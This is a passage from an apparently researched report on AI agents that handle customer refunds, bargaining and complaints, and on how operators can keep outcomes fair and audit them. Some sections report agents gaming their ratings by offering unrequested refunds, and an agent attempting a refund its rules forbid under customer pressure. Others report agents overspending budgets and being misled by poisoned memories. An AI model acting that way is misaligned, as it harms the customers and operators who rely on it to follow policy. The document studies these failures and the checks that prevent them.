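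Anthropic found that instructions to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for their items, but they had also asked for higher prices in their interviews, and the gap shrank to about $1 once Anthropic adjusted for this. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others. In the MIT-led competition, too, dominance brought no clear benefit when price was the only issue. But Anthropic's sample of 69 people was too small to rule out an effect. Its results are consistent with aggressive buyers doing anything from saving about $3.30 to paying about $4.50 more, so tough instructions could still matter as much as the choice of model.

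The participants were volunteers from an AI company, trading cheap goods with colleagues they would see again, and no business was trying to profit from them. The agents also chose which deals to pursue, so part of Opus's apparent skill at haggling may have come from finding better opportunities.

### Writing instructions for an agent

People using the same model may get different results because they give it different instructions. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had participants write instructions for two agents, one buying a used Toyota Camry and one selling it. The seller could otherwise trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could otherwise get one from a dealer for $22,000, so each deal divided $4,000 between them. Participants saw examples of good and bad instructions and could run as many trial negotiations as they liked before submitting their own. Their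 agents then negotiated with other participants' agents.

Outcomes varied at least as much when AI agents bargained as when people bargained over the same car themselves. All participants had the same facts and the same goal, so the variation had to come from the instructions they wrote or from chance. A numerical representation of the instructions' text explained 63 per cent of the variation. The writers' characteristics, including gender and personality, explained about 17 per cent, although the agents had no information about the writers.

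eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* gives more detail, though eLLMo sells simulated shoppers and has a commercial interest in the result. By its account, 299 people wrote instructions and 304 took part in the human negotiations. Women did worse than men as sellers when people bargained directly, but women's agents did better than men's. About 35 per cent of the human deals split the $4,000 equally, compared with 14 per cent of the agents' deals.

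Ayres and Siegelman's testers all used the same script, so the gaps they found came from how the car dealers treated them. Here nobody could see the writer's gender, and the gap came from the instructions. Hiding users' identities from a refund agent would prevent gaps caused by how the agent treats different users, but not gaps caused by the instructions users write.

Imas and colleagues use the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an AI agent so that it pursues what you want. This is hard to measure in ordinary life, because a user whose agent pays a high price may not care much about the price. The experiment avoided this problem by paying all participants according to the share of the $4,000 that their agents won. But the payments were small. An agent that split every deal equally earned its writer $2, and one that took everything in both roles would have earned $4. Some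 low scores may reflect a lack of effort rather than a lack of skill.

Imas and colleagues also report that better models made little difference, which is almost the opposite of what *Project Deal* found. One possible reason is that Anthropic had Claude interview people about what they wanted, which may have evened out differences in how well they could explain it. In the car study, people wrote the instructions themselves. Anthropic also compared only aggressive instructions with the rest, while the figure of 63 per cent covers everything in the instructions.

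### When the agent makes a costly mistake

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured what a mismatch between agents costs at higher prices. Nine models, from GPT-3.5 to o3, bargained as buyers and sellers over electronics, vehicles and homes. The buyer had access to the retail price and its user's budget, and the seller also had access to the wholesale cost. To compare strong and weak agents, the researchers used 39 cases in which all seven pairings in the table below reached a deal.

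| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average discount | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | (baseline) |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | about +2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | about +2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | about +1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −7% |

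A weak seller lost much more than a weak buyer did, and the same was true across the wider experiment. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. If refunds work the same way, the shop's choice of model would affect the customer's result more than the customer's choice would.

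The average payment in these cases was about $1.4 million, so homes dominate the last column, and the percentages may not hold for cheaper items such as a lamp. The column shows changes in price rather than profit. If the price falls and the seller's costs stay the same, its profit falls by a larger percentage than the price.

Some agents also overspent their users' budgets. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded the buyer's budget at a rate of 11.8 per cent and GPT-3.5 at 6.3 per cent, while the other seven models stayed below 5 per cent. This happened when the budget was below the retail price, so it would mostly hurt people with the least money. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes an agent that had $500 to spend on a $1,000 iPhone and agreed to pay $900. These are old models, and the strongest models that Liang and Xu tested in 2026 never accepted a contract that lost money.

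Buyer agents with generous budgets tended to accept the first price within their limit, and their average discount was almost 9 points smaller than the one agents with the tightest budgets got. Some revealed their budget when the seller asked and then paid more than the retail price. If Lee told an agent that $5 would be fine, the agent might similarly settle for $5 even if the shop was ready to pay $20.

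Telling an agent to keep the limit secret may not be enough. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) gave a buyer agent a written description of its user and found that a seller could work out from the conversation, almost dollar for dollar, how much the user would pay. They conclude that better instructions can't fix this, because the agent reveals the information by behaving as its user would. If an agent knew that Lee was easygoing and disliked fuss, it might sound that way too, and the shop's agent could offer less.

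### Persistence without effort

AI agents can now also make the phone calls that many customers put off. PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026) reports that Grok Bot, an agent from the AI company SpaceXSI, calls businesses for paying subscribers, works through phone menus, waits on hold and negotiates bills. The user can follow a live transcript. EconoTimes' *Grok Adds Approval-Based Calling for Verified U.S. Users* reports that the user must approve each call and that Grok must identify itself as a virtual assistant.

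When an agent writes the messages, it is worth asking for much longer. Suppose another message has a 10 per cent chance of winning a $20 credit. The message is worth $2 on average, so a user who would pay more than $2 to avoid writing it will stop. If an agent can send it for 10 cents, it is worth sending until the chance of success falls below 0.5 per cent.

This undermines any policy that was affordable only because most people gave up. In the earlier example, the lamp shop delivered 400 parcels late in one month and paid $20 to each of the 100 customers who persisted. The table shows what happens as agents persist for more of the affected customers.

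| Customers who persist | Cost at $20 each | Credit that keeps the cost at $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2,000 | $20 |
| 200 | $4,000 | $10 |
| 400 | $8,000 | $5 |

The middle row may be the worst for customers like Lee. The 200 people who don't persist still get nothing. If the shop keeps paying $20 and recovers the cost through its prices, they also help pay for twice as many credits as before. Once everyone has an agent, all 400 customers get the same amount.

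For entitlements, the extra cost is money the shop already owed. If only 150 of the 400 customers used to claim back their $6 delivery fee, the shop kept $1,500 that belonged to the other 250. Agents that claim the fee for everyone would correct this, and the shop couldn't fairly call it abuse.

Companies are automating their side as well. SpaceXSI (2026) uses Grok Bot for its own customer support and says it has resolved requests for as little as 20 to 30 cents each. Persistence may then become less effective. If each contact with staff costs a shop $8, paying a $20 credit is cheaper than answering three more calls. At 25 cents a contact, the shop could refuse 80 times before spending $20. A customer's agent could also keep asking at little cost.

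Queues could also get longer for people who still make their own calls. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to make communication easier but also cause congestion. Grok Bot can stay on hold for an hour, though PYMNTS notes that long calls use up part of the subscriber's weekly allowance. A parent phoning during a lunch break would wait behind the agents and might have to hang up before getting through.

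Public agencies with fixed budgets face a harder version of the problem if they ration help partly through the effort of applying, like the agencies Lipsky described. If AI removed that effort, they would have to decide more openly whom to help first. They could also add a step that software can't do, such as an in-person appointment, but this would again favour people with time to spare.

### Complaints written with AI

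The best evidence that AI help works comes from written complaints to American financial companies. In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) analysed more than 1.1 million complaints that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published between March 2015 and March 2024. They used a detection program to estimate how likely each complaint was to have been written by AI. The share scoring 99 per cent or more rose from close to zero before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 9.8 per cent by March 2024.

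After ChatGPT's release, companies granted monetary or other relief for 49.3 per cent of complaints that looked AI-written and 39.9 per cent of those that looked human-written. The gap doesn't measure AI's effect, because people who used AI may have had different problems or differed in other ways.

To separate the effect of AI from the kind of person who chooses it, Shin and colleagues used instrumental variables, which are factors that influence whether people use AI but should not affect the result in any other way. They chose two features of the complainant's area, the share of households with internet access and the share of residents who spoke a language other than English at home. AI-written complaints were more common where either share was high. Using these differences between areas, and controlling for each complaint's subject and content, the researchers estimated that AI raised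 the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.9 to 8.9.

The method fails if the two features affect relief in some other way. Shin and colleagues checked this with 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT and found that neither feature predicted relief. The check can't rule out another change that reached the same areas at about the same time as ChatGPT. AI may also have prompted complaints from people who would otherwise have stayed silent, and their cases may have been different.

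To get around these problems, the researchers ran experiments that changed the writing of a complaint but not its facts. They had ChatGPT edit 20 real complaints to make them clearer, more coherent or more professional, then asked 301 people how likely they would be to offer compensation, on a scale from 1 to 7. The edited versions scored about 0.31 points higher than the originals. In a pilot study, complaints that companies had compensated scored 0.53 points higher than those they hadn't, so the effect of editing was more than half as large as that difference.

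The gain was almost the same, 0.32 points, among 303 people with college degrees and work experience in finance. In a last experiment, which used new complaints and kept the edited versions the same length as the originals, the gain was 0.17 points. Longer text may therefore explain part of the earlier effect, though the complaints also differed. None of the participants had real money to hand out.

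People made the decisions in these experiments, and most likely in much of the complaint data. An AI agent may respond less to polished writing. Priest found only small average effects of style when AI systems judged complaints from the same database.

### Why some AI letters fail

Michelle Couch-Friedman, a consumer advocate who takes up travellers' disputes with companies, has seen AI make complaints worse. In *Using AI to write complaint letters?* (2026), she describes letters that sound like aggressive legal briefs. They threaten action, accuse the company of fraud, set deadlines and demand far too much money, and some cite laws that don't exist. Companies often ignore these letters, she writes, and may even blacklist the customer.

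One traveller bought a $25,000 ring on the first night of a cruise and regretted it when she got home. Because of how she framed her question to Claude, it told her she was a victim of fraud and predatory sales practices. She still had the ring and had no claim to a refund, but on Claude's advice she disputed the charge with her credit card company.

Couch-Friedman mostly hears from travellers whose complaints have failed, so her cases can't show how often AI-written letters fail. They do show a risk that the experiments excluded by design. Shin and colleagues used AI only to present a complaint better, whereas the travellers also let it decide what had gone wrong, what the law required and how much to ask for.

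Shin and colleagues asked 212 people what they would want AI to improve in a complaint. Clarity came first, and assertiveness was much lower on the list. The same model may write very different letters for a user who asks for help with clarity and one who asks how to win.

Companies may also have changed how they read such letters. The complaint data end in March 2024, when fewer than one complaint in ten looked AI-written. At that time, a well-organised letter could still suggest that the customer had taken trouble over a serious problem. As more people use AI, staff can infer less about a case from a polished letter, and those who have seen many invented legal citations may start to distrust polished letters. Shin and colleagues couldn't test this, because the public records don't identify who handled each complaint.

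### Does AI help narrow the gap or widen it?

Help with wording has probably narrowed the gap so far. Shin and colleagues found that, without AI, the people who used it would have been less likely to get relief than otherwise similar people who didn't. AI use also rose first in areas where more people spoke a language other than English at home, and evened out later. The researchers suggest building writing help into official complaint forms, so that people wouldn't need to find a tool and learn to use it. That could also reach some people who don't use chatbots, though not those without internet access.

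In bargaining, the gap may widen if people who pay get better agents, and companies already sell such agents. CarEdge has an AI negotiator for car buyers, and Fortune's *This 30 year old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle* (2025) reports the CarEdge chief executive's claim that it can take thousands of dollars off the price. Such services may still help some of the people who now pay most. CarEdge's agent contacts dealers under an alias, which could hide some of the cues dealers use to guess the most a buyer will pay, and people who hate haggling can avoid it.

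Equal access to a good model wouldn't remove differences in machine fluency, but the agent could make up for some of them by asking questions. Lee would probably never write a strategic playbook for a $20 credit, but an agent that interviewed its user, as Claude did in *Project Deal*, could ask how the delay had affected Lee and learn about the spoiled weekend.

How much the agent's quality matters depends on the shop's policy. If the policy pays anyone who states the facts and asks, as the airline rules in *τ-bench* do for eligible passengers, a free agent can get the full amount as easily as an expensive one. If the amount is negotiable, customers have a reason to pay for a better agent, and those who can't afford one may get less without knowing it.

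## What can an operator do to keep allocations fair?

Customers can only haggle over what the operator leaves open. An operator that wants Lee and Morgan treated alike can decide more of the outcome in advance, or control which information goes into the decision. Every such policy has a downside for someone, and researchers have tested some far more thoroughly than others.

### A fixed schedule of remedies

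The shop could replace "a significant impact" with a table that adds a credit of $5 for a parcel three or four days late, $10 for five to nine days and $20 for anything longer. The database records how late each parcel is, so the agent doesn't have to decide the amount and Morgan's three paragraphs can't change it.

The best evidence for a schedule is how often agents disagree without one. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 40 return requests with ten simulated customers. The requests depend on unclear clauses in Amazon's return policy, such as the condition that goods be "unused". All four models tested reached the same outcome in only 4.2 per cent of the 400 scenarios. In repeat runs of a smaller set, GPT-4.1 matched its own earlier outcome 69.5 per cent of the time, GPT-5 34.2 per cent and GPT-OSS-120B 28.6 per cent. The simulated customers also varied from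 run to run, which accounts for part of the inconsistency. Extraverted and neurotic customers did slightly better than others and agreeable ones slightly worse, though the correlations were tiny (about 0.1 or less).

Borkakoty and colleagues then clarified the unclear clauses for 80 of the scenarios, and an AI judge's average scores rose for every quality it rated, including adherence to the policy. A block of binding rules in the agent's prompt did worse than the clarified policy, because it forced agents into outcomes that contradicted their own reasoning. The judge didn't rate whether customers whose cases had the same facts got the same result, so the binding rules may still have been fairer. It is probably safer to publish the schedule and let software calculate the sum. The refund rules in *trajectory-judge* (2026) take this approach, requiring the agent to confirm eligibility before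 moving any money and then refund exactly the amount that the check authorised.

A compensation schedule helps quiet customers but leaves those with unusual losses worse off. A customer whose lamp was a wedding present and arrived after the wedding gets the same $10 as one who hardly noticed the delay. The schedule can also be consistent but set too low.

### Offering the remedy unasked

Even with a schedule, customers who never complain get nothing. The shop could have its software pay everyone whose parcel was late as soon as the database shows the delay. In the earlier example of 400 late parcels, everyone would get $5, and the persistent customers would each get $15 less than before, unless the shop chose to spend more in total. The shop has no such choice with entitlements, because it already owes the money.

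None of the experiments tested automatic payment, so the case for it rests on this arithmetic and on evidence that many people don't ask. Automatic payment also works only for failures that appear in the records. The records won't show that a delay spoiled someone's weekend, but the agent can ask every affected customer whether the delay caused any other cost or problem.

An agent shouldn't decide when to offer customers unrequested payments. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a service agent that began offering refunds nobody had requested because its memory linked refunds with good ratings. The researchers gave seven models 40 cases from sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and feedback. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated the kind of action that had earned good ratings, against the interests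 of the user or the company, in more than 60 per cent of cases. The histories were written to encourage this behaviour, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. A shop can avoid the problem by allowing unrequested payments only when its database shows that a set condition has been met, such as a delay of more than two days.

### Extending an exception to everyone with the same facts

Some concessions will always fall outside the schedule. An operator can require whoever grants an exception to record the facts that justified it, then have software find and pay every other customer in the same situation. If 80 customers match Morgan's case, a $20 credit for Morgan costs $1,600. The manager then has to ask whether the exception makes sense as a rule, which is a better question than whether it will end Morgan's complaint.

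This policy helps customers who didn't ask, but it may hurt people with rare problems, because a manager worried about the total cost may refuse an exception that would have been right for one person. Staff can also get around the policy by describing a case so narrowly that no other customer matches.

The matching should run on recorded facts, because an agent that relies on its memory of earlier cases may draw the wrong rule from them. *MemEvoBench* gives customer service examples in which the rule can be too generous or too strict. One agent remembers full refunds for lost parcels, so it tells a customer they can claim a full refund when only one accessory is missing from a delivery they signed for. Another remembers a seven-day return period but not that it covers only unworn goods, so it encourages a customer to return scuffed shoes. A third remembers that free gifts had no warranty,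 so it discourages a valid claim for broken earbuds.

The benchmark measures this by giving a model a pool of accurate and misleading memories, then asking three related questions one at a time and adding each answer to the pool. In some runs, simulated users also praise risky shortcuts and criticise cautious answers, just as a customer might give a top rating for a refund that broke the rules. The table averages the published results for nine models on questions from seven fields, including customer service.

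| Share of answers that were unsafe or misleading | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading memories | 76% | 78% | 75% |
| Misleading memories and biased feedback | 76% | 84% | 86% |
| The same, with tools to correct memories and search the web | 39% | 46% | 50% |

The researchers chose questions and memories that would mislead, so these rates don't describe an ordinary agent. The memories still raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of bad answers to first-round questions from 27 per cent to 67 per cent. Correction tools halved the initial error rate but didn't stop it rising under biased feedback. An operator that wants its agent to learn from exceptions should store each one with its conditions, have a person approve any general rule, and keep satisfaction ratings out of the agent's memory.

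### Separating the facts from the decision

One component can talk to the customer and fill in a form with the order number, the length of the delay, any other losses and the evidence for them. Another component then decides from the form alone, without access to the customer's tone, vocabulary or number of messages. This second component can be ordinary software if the rules are exact, or another model if they require judgment.

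Separate checks are good at stopping payments that a policy forbids. In a test in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), a user who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to PayPal and threatened to complain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund, although its instructions forbade it. With an added check that compared the two payment methods, the agent refused and passed the case to a person. *PolicyGuide* (2026) keeps each account-changing tool locked until other tools have confirmed the facts that the policy requires. It also tells the checking model not to add conditions of its own, which protects customers from invented requirements.

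Such checks add little time or expense. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) ran a separate policy engine on all 164 airline and retail tasks in *τ²-Bench*. Compliance improved, and agents completed as many tasks as before. Average running time changed by less than 7 per cent and average cost by less than 4 per cent.

These results concern forbidden payments, so they don't show that two customers with the same facts would get the same discretionary credit. The closest evidence is Priest's experiment, in which rewriting complaints in one style shrank the gaps between groups but left individual decisions about as inconsistent as before. A short form may work better because it leaves less wording to vary than a rewritten complaint does, but this needs testing.

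The policy fails if persuasive wording still influences how the form is filled in. When Morgan writes that the weekend was ruined, something has to decide whether to tick "significant loss". Fields for countable things, such as the price of a replacement lamp, leave less room for persuasion. Customers should also see the completed form and be able to correct it before the decision. The form needs a route to a person, because anyone whose problem has no box on it otherwise loses out.

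Developers can also weaken controls of this kind as they add features. Sikaroudi's Concordat library, which hides forbidden tools from the model, also guards against this. If a developer builds a new version of a refund agent with an "instant refund" that skips the identity check and human approval, the library rejects the new version before it can run.

### Reopening a decision only for new facts

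Under this policy, the system stores the facts behind each decision and checks every follow-up against them. If a follow-up adds or corrects a fact, or cites a clause the agent overlooked, the agent decides again. Otherwise, it keeps its decision and explains it. Neither Morgan's three follow-ups nor a new chat would have changed the decision.

The *Jagged Judges* results support the policy, since judges who changed their minds under pressure mostly moved away from the right answer. But the policy also preserves mistakes. Suppose an agent wrongly refuses to refund the delivery fee to 50 customers, and in 30 of those cases it had the right dates but misapplied the rule. Those 30 customers have no new fact to offer, and many won't know which clause to cite. So each customer should get one review by a component that hasn't seen the first answer, without having to supply anything new. The shop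 should also recheck a random sample of refusals, because customers who accept a wrong answer won't ask for a review.

### Referring cases to a person

A person can deal with facts that no schedule foresaw. The four models in *DRIP-R* passed 16 per cent of cases to a person, and their conversations in those cases stayed close to the policy to the end, partly because a handover is easy to justify. But a handover postpones the decision, and people may not agree on it either. When Borkakoty and colleagues had two people mark the plausible outcomes for ten of the tasks, the two disagreed substantially.

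The trigger for a referral matters as much as who receives it. AWS's sample instructions use frustration as a trigger, which favours Morgan over Lee. Better triggers are facts, such as an unusual loss, a conflict between the customer's account and the database, or a risk to someone's health or housing. Where the law entitles everyone to speak to a person, the operator must also refer anyone who asks.

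Staff time is limited, so a rule that refers too many cases to staff makes everyone in the queue wait longer. If an operator gets 1,000 cases a week and refers 16 per cent of them to staff who can handle 100 a week, the queue grows by 60 every week.

### Rationing exceptions over time

A manager facing such limits may cap the number of exceptions. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) works out how best to use *K* exceptions over *T* periods. In each period of its model, a caseworker has one housing place and two households. The default rule gives the place to the household in greater need. An exception gives it to the other household, and is worth making only if that household would benefit more. The gain is the difference between the two benefits, or zero if the needier household would benefit more.

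Let *V*(*τ*, *k*) be the total benefit the caseworker can expect with *τ* periods and *k* exceptions left. Using an exception now leaves one fewer for later, so it is worthwhile only if the gain is at least

*V*(*τ* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*τ* − 1, *k* − 1)

This threshold is the value of saving the exception. It is high when many periods remain and low when many exceptions do.

If a caseworker has one exception to use over two periods, the threshold in the second is zero because there is nothing to save for. The threshold in the first is the average gain the exception would bring in the second. Suppose each household's benefit follows an exponential distribution with an average of 100 points. Half the time an exception gains nothing, and otherwise it gains 100 points on average, so the first period's threshold is 50. The probability that the first period's gain exceeds 50 is ½*e*^(−1/2), or about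 30 per cent. The exception is therefore still available in the second period about 70 per cent of the time, and the caseworker has a use for it in half of those cases.

The table compares this with granting the exception at the first opportunity and with waiting to see both cases.

| How the caseworker decides | Exception used in period 1 | Exception used in period 2 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
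| At the first gain of any size | 50% | 25% | 75 |
| By the threshold | 30% | 35% | 80 |
| After seeing both cases | 37.5% | 37.5% | 88 |

People who arrive late do badly when the caseworker grants exceptions first come, first served. The threshold corrects this on average, but identical cases still fare differently depending on when they arrive. In period 1, a household that would gain 40 points more is refused and one that would gain 60 points more is certain to get the exception, but either would have a 70 per cent chance in period 2. The differences grow with more periods. With one exception and four periods, the thresholds are about 103, 80, 50 and 0.

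Deciding both cases together treats them equally and produces the largest gain, but the first household has to wait. An agency could decide on furniture grants this way once a month, but not on emergency shelter for a family that needs a bed that night.

How often the caseworker should use exceptions depends on how much the gains vary from one exception to another, not on how large they are. Holding back makes sense when a few exceptions are worth far more than the rest, but there is little point in waiting when all the worthwhile ones bring similar gains.

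Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with housing placements in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, counting a placement as an exception if it differed from what a simple decision tree predicted. The odds of an exception were 24 per cent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and 41 per cent lower in December than in October, when the federal fiscal year starts. Caseworkers may have been using up their discretion early, but staffing or a different mix of cases could produce the same pattern. The model also maximizes total benefit, and each exception passes over the needier household. An office that puts need first would have to define benefit differently.

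### How to audit the agent

An operator should test its agent before launch and after every change of model, policy or tone. In *DRIP-R*, agents on all four models refused more refunds when instructed to be direct than when instructed to be very helpful.

The auditor starts by rewriting real complaints as matched pairs, two versions that differ only in style, name or pressure, and sends each version to the agent in a separate conversation. Someone who hasn't seen the decisions then checks that the rewriting didn't change the facts. Priest used two language models as checkers, and planned to rely on a checker only if it caught at least 80 per cent of the changes in a set of deliberately altered complaints.

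The operator can then run the same text several times, because an agent's decision can change between runs. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a medical agent ten times on each of 16 unchanged cases. Its decisions differed in 8.7 per cent of the comparisons between runs. The rate was 2.2 per cent for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9 per cent for urging caution with controlled drugs, for which the agent had no written criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 per cent. A majority vote of five runs removed 39 per cent of the main model's inconsistency.

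Without this baseline, an auditor could mistake chance for bias. The opposite mistake is also easy. If an agent grants a credit with probability *p*₁ for one version and *p*₂ for the other, the share of pairs that disagree is

*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) + (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The first two terms are the average disagreement between repeat runs of the same version, and the last is the effect of the difference between versions. With chances of 30 and 40 per cent, repeat runs would disagree 45 per cent of the time on average and matched pairs 46 per cent, so a serious ten-point gap adds only one point of disagreement. The auditor therefore has to look at the direction of the disagreements. McNemar's test checks whether one version does better in more of the disagreeing pairs than would be expected by chance.

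The audit must also check that relevant facts still change the agent's decisions, since an agent that refuses everybody passes every matched-pair test. The auditor adds a relevant fact to some complaints, such as a receipt for a replacement lamp, and removes one from others. Priest also multiplied every dollar amount by ten. If the agent's decisions don't change when the policy requires it, the agent isn't using the facts of the case.

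The report should then give group disparity and arbitrariness separately. Group disparity is the net difference in outcomes between the two kinds of version, and arbitrariness is the share of pairs that disagree, which should be shown beside the rate for repeat runs. *AgentFairBench* (2026) warns against mixing this pairwise measure of arbitrariness with one that counts any case where not all the versions agree. If an agent grants a credit at random 10 per cent of the time, two runs disagree in 18 per cent of cases, but six runs fail to all agree in 47 per cent.

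### How many pairs are enough?

To find the sample size, score a pair +1 if only the first version wins the credit, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if the agent treats them alike. When a share *d* of pairs disagree, the average score over *n* pairs has a standard error of about √(*d*/*n*). To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap *g* at the 5 per cent significance level, the gap must be 2.8 standard errors wide (1.96 + 0.84). This gives

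*n* = 7.84 × *d* / *g*²

If 4 per cent of pairs disagree and the auditor wants to detect a gap of half a percentage point, the audit needs 7.84 × 0.04 / 0.005², or about 12,500 pairs. That gap is roughly the largest that Priest found in payments on the held-out complaints. About 500 of the pairs would disagree, perhaps 280 in favour of one style and 220 in favour of the other. Each pair should come from a different complaint, because several rewrites of one complaint give less information than the same number of separate complaints.

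Arbitrariness is much easier to measure than a group gap. With 500 pairs, an auditor could estimate the 4 per cent figure to within about 1.7 points, but could reliably detect a group gap only if it was 2.5 points or more. A small audit that finds no group disparity may therefore be very weak evidence that none exists. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) addresses this by reporting, alongside each estimate, the smallest effect it could have detected.

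Small gaps also need a second test. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) repeated a published bias audit and found a ratings gap about half as large as the original. The gap was no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons. An operator that rebuilds its agent after one small finding may be fixing a gap that doesn't exist. Operators should also rerun the whole audit after any fix, since Priest's rewriting step reversed two of one system's gaps.

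### Lee and Morgan under each policy

At present Lee gets $6 and Morgan gets $26. The table is for a case where the agent first offered Morgan a $5 credit and the shop uses the schedule above.

| Policy | Lee | Morgan |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule, on request or unasked | $16 | $16 |
| Morgan's credit extended to everyone whose parcel was equally late | $26 | $26 |
| Both answer the same questions, and the decision uses only the form | $26 | $26 |
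| Decision reopened only for new facts | $6 | $11 |
| Referral to a person when the customer is frustrated | $6 | $26 or more |

The third row assumes that a spoiled weekend earns the full credit. If it doesn't, Morgan and Lee both get $6. Reopening decisions only for new facts stops the reward for persistence, but Morgan still gains from mentioning the weekend at the start. Asking Lee about it would remove that advantage too. Referral for frustration is the only policy in the table that could widen the gap.

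### A shop, an airline and a welfare office

The *Budgeting Discretion* model suggests judging where to keep discretion by how much the best exceptions are worth. At the lamp shop, a credit can't exceed $20, so even a perfectly chosen exception does little good, and checking a hard-luck story would often cost more than the credit. The shop can pay credits automatically from a fixed schedule and give up the rest of its discretion over late parcels.

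An airline that cancels a flight knows which passengers are affected. If it owes or wants to give each of 180 passengers $50, it can pay them all for $9,000 without waiting for complaints. Paying only those who complain might cost $1,500, but 150 passengers would get nothing because they didn't ask. Passengers' losses also differ. Most lose an afternoon, but one may miss an operation or run out of medicine, so giving the next free seats to whoever reaches the agent first would do more harm than good. The airline could instead ask every passenger about urgent needs, compare the answers before assigning any seats, and have staff decide the hard cases. It can reimburse extra costs when passengers provide receipts.

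A welfare office has the strongest reason to keep discretion, because its applicants have nowhere else to go and a small payment at the right moment may stop an eviction. No schedule can list every such case. Some of the providers interviewed in *Walking the Talk of Social Equity?* used their discretion to help people whom others considered undeserving. Removing that discretion would make decisions more uniform but leave some people homeless.

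That doesn't justify giving the discretion to a language model, because the models' rankings of St. Louis households agreed so little when repeated. The agent can pay what the rules clearly require and ask every applicant the same questions. Caseworkers can then decide the exceptions, reviewing requests together when nobody is in immediate danger. To protect people who apply late in the year, the office could release 5 per cent of its exceptions each month and hold the other 40 per cent for emergencies, though somebody refused in March may then see money left over in December. If caseworkers keep making the same exception, the office can turn it into a rule so that later applicants don't need to ask.

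## What do the law and developers' rules for model behaviour require?

Before an operator writes any rules for its agent, the developer has trained the underlying model to treat operators and users in certain ways. The law also limits what either company may do.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a long document on how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026) addresses Claude itself. The *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules outrank the operator's, which outrank the user's. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

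Anthropic tells Claude to treat an operator much as an employee treats a reasonable employer, and to follow instructions that plausibly have a legitimate business reason even if the operator doesn't state it. A shop can therefore cap credits at $20, or tell Claude not to mention them, without explaining why. But an operator may not use Claude against its own users. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere. It should also refuse to pressure them with false urgency, break consumer protection law or discriminate illegally.

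In a worked example from OpenAI, a newspaper's agent must ask subscribers to reconsider before they cancel. The agent may ask once, but it should show subscribers another way to cancel if they decline to discuss it.

Both companies also want their models to resist manipulation. Under the chain of command, a customer who claims to be the shop's manager still has only a customer's authority. OpenAI adds that the way a user phrases an objective question shouldn't change the facts in the answer. Anthropic tells Claude to be warier of requests to loosen its behaviour than of requests to be more careful. These rules help with the $6 delivery fee, which has a right answer, but they don't settle whether Morgan's weekend makes a delay "significant".

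OpenAI asks its models to decide consistently regardless of demographic details, beliefs or values when these don't affect the correct response. Anthropic lists fairness and equality among the values Claude should weigh. Neither company tells its model to give the same amount to two customers who present the same facts in separate conversations. The model couldn't check whether it had, because the agent serving Lee can't see Morgan's chat.

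Anthropic's advice on requests from people Claude can't identify comes closest to such a rule. Claude should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would work best as a policy for all of them. This would help two customers who write alike, but Lee and Morgan sent very different messages, so Claude would place them in different groups unless it first asked Lee what the delay had cost.

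### May an agent bluff?

Suppose the agent offers Morgan $5, Morgan asks for more, and the shop's limit is $20. The table applies Anthropic's honesty rules to some possible replies.

| Reply | Accurate? | Consistent with Anthropic's rules? |
|---|---|---|
| "I can offer you $5." | Yes | Yes |
| "I can't discuss our limits." | Yes, if the shop keeps them confidential | Yes |
| "Most customers accept $5." | Perhaps | No, if the aim is to suggest that $5 is the limit |
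| "$5 is the best I can do." | No | No |
| "We never make exceptions." | No | No |

Anthropic wants Claude to practically never lie, even in small ways, and not to create false impressions with technically true statements. It also wants Claude to share relevant information by default, but accepts that an operator's legitimate business reasons can outweigh this. Claude may therefore stay silent about an exception but may not deny that it exists.

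OpenAI's *Model Spec* is less clear. By default, it prohibits making false statements and deliberately withholding information that would materially change what the user believes. It also lets operators keep their instructions confidential. The rule against withholding information conflicts with this confidentiality when the confidential instruction would get the customer paid.

The main argument for bluffing is that people expect it when they bargain. The American Bar Association forbids lawyers to make false statements of material fact to others, but its official commentary says that claims about what settlement a client would accept ordinarily aren't statements of material fact. Such claims deceive nobody if neither side takes them at face value. Complete candour also costs money, as it did for the model sellers that revealed their lowest price in the house sale.

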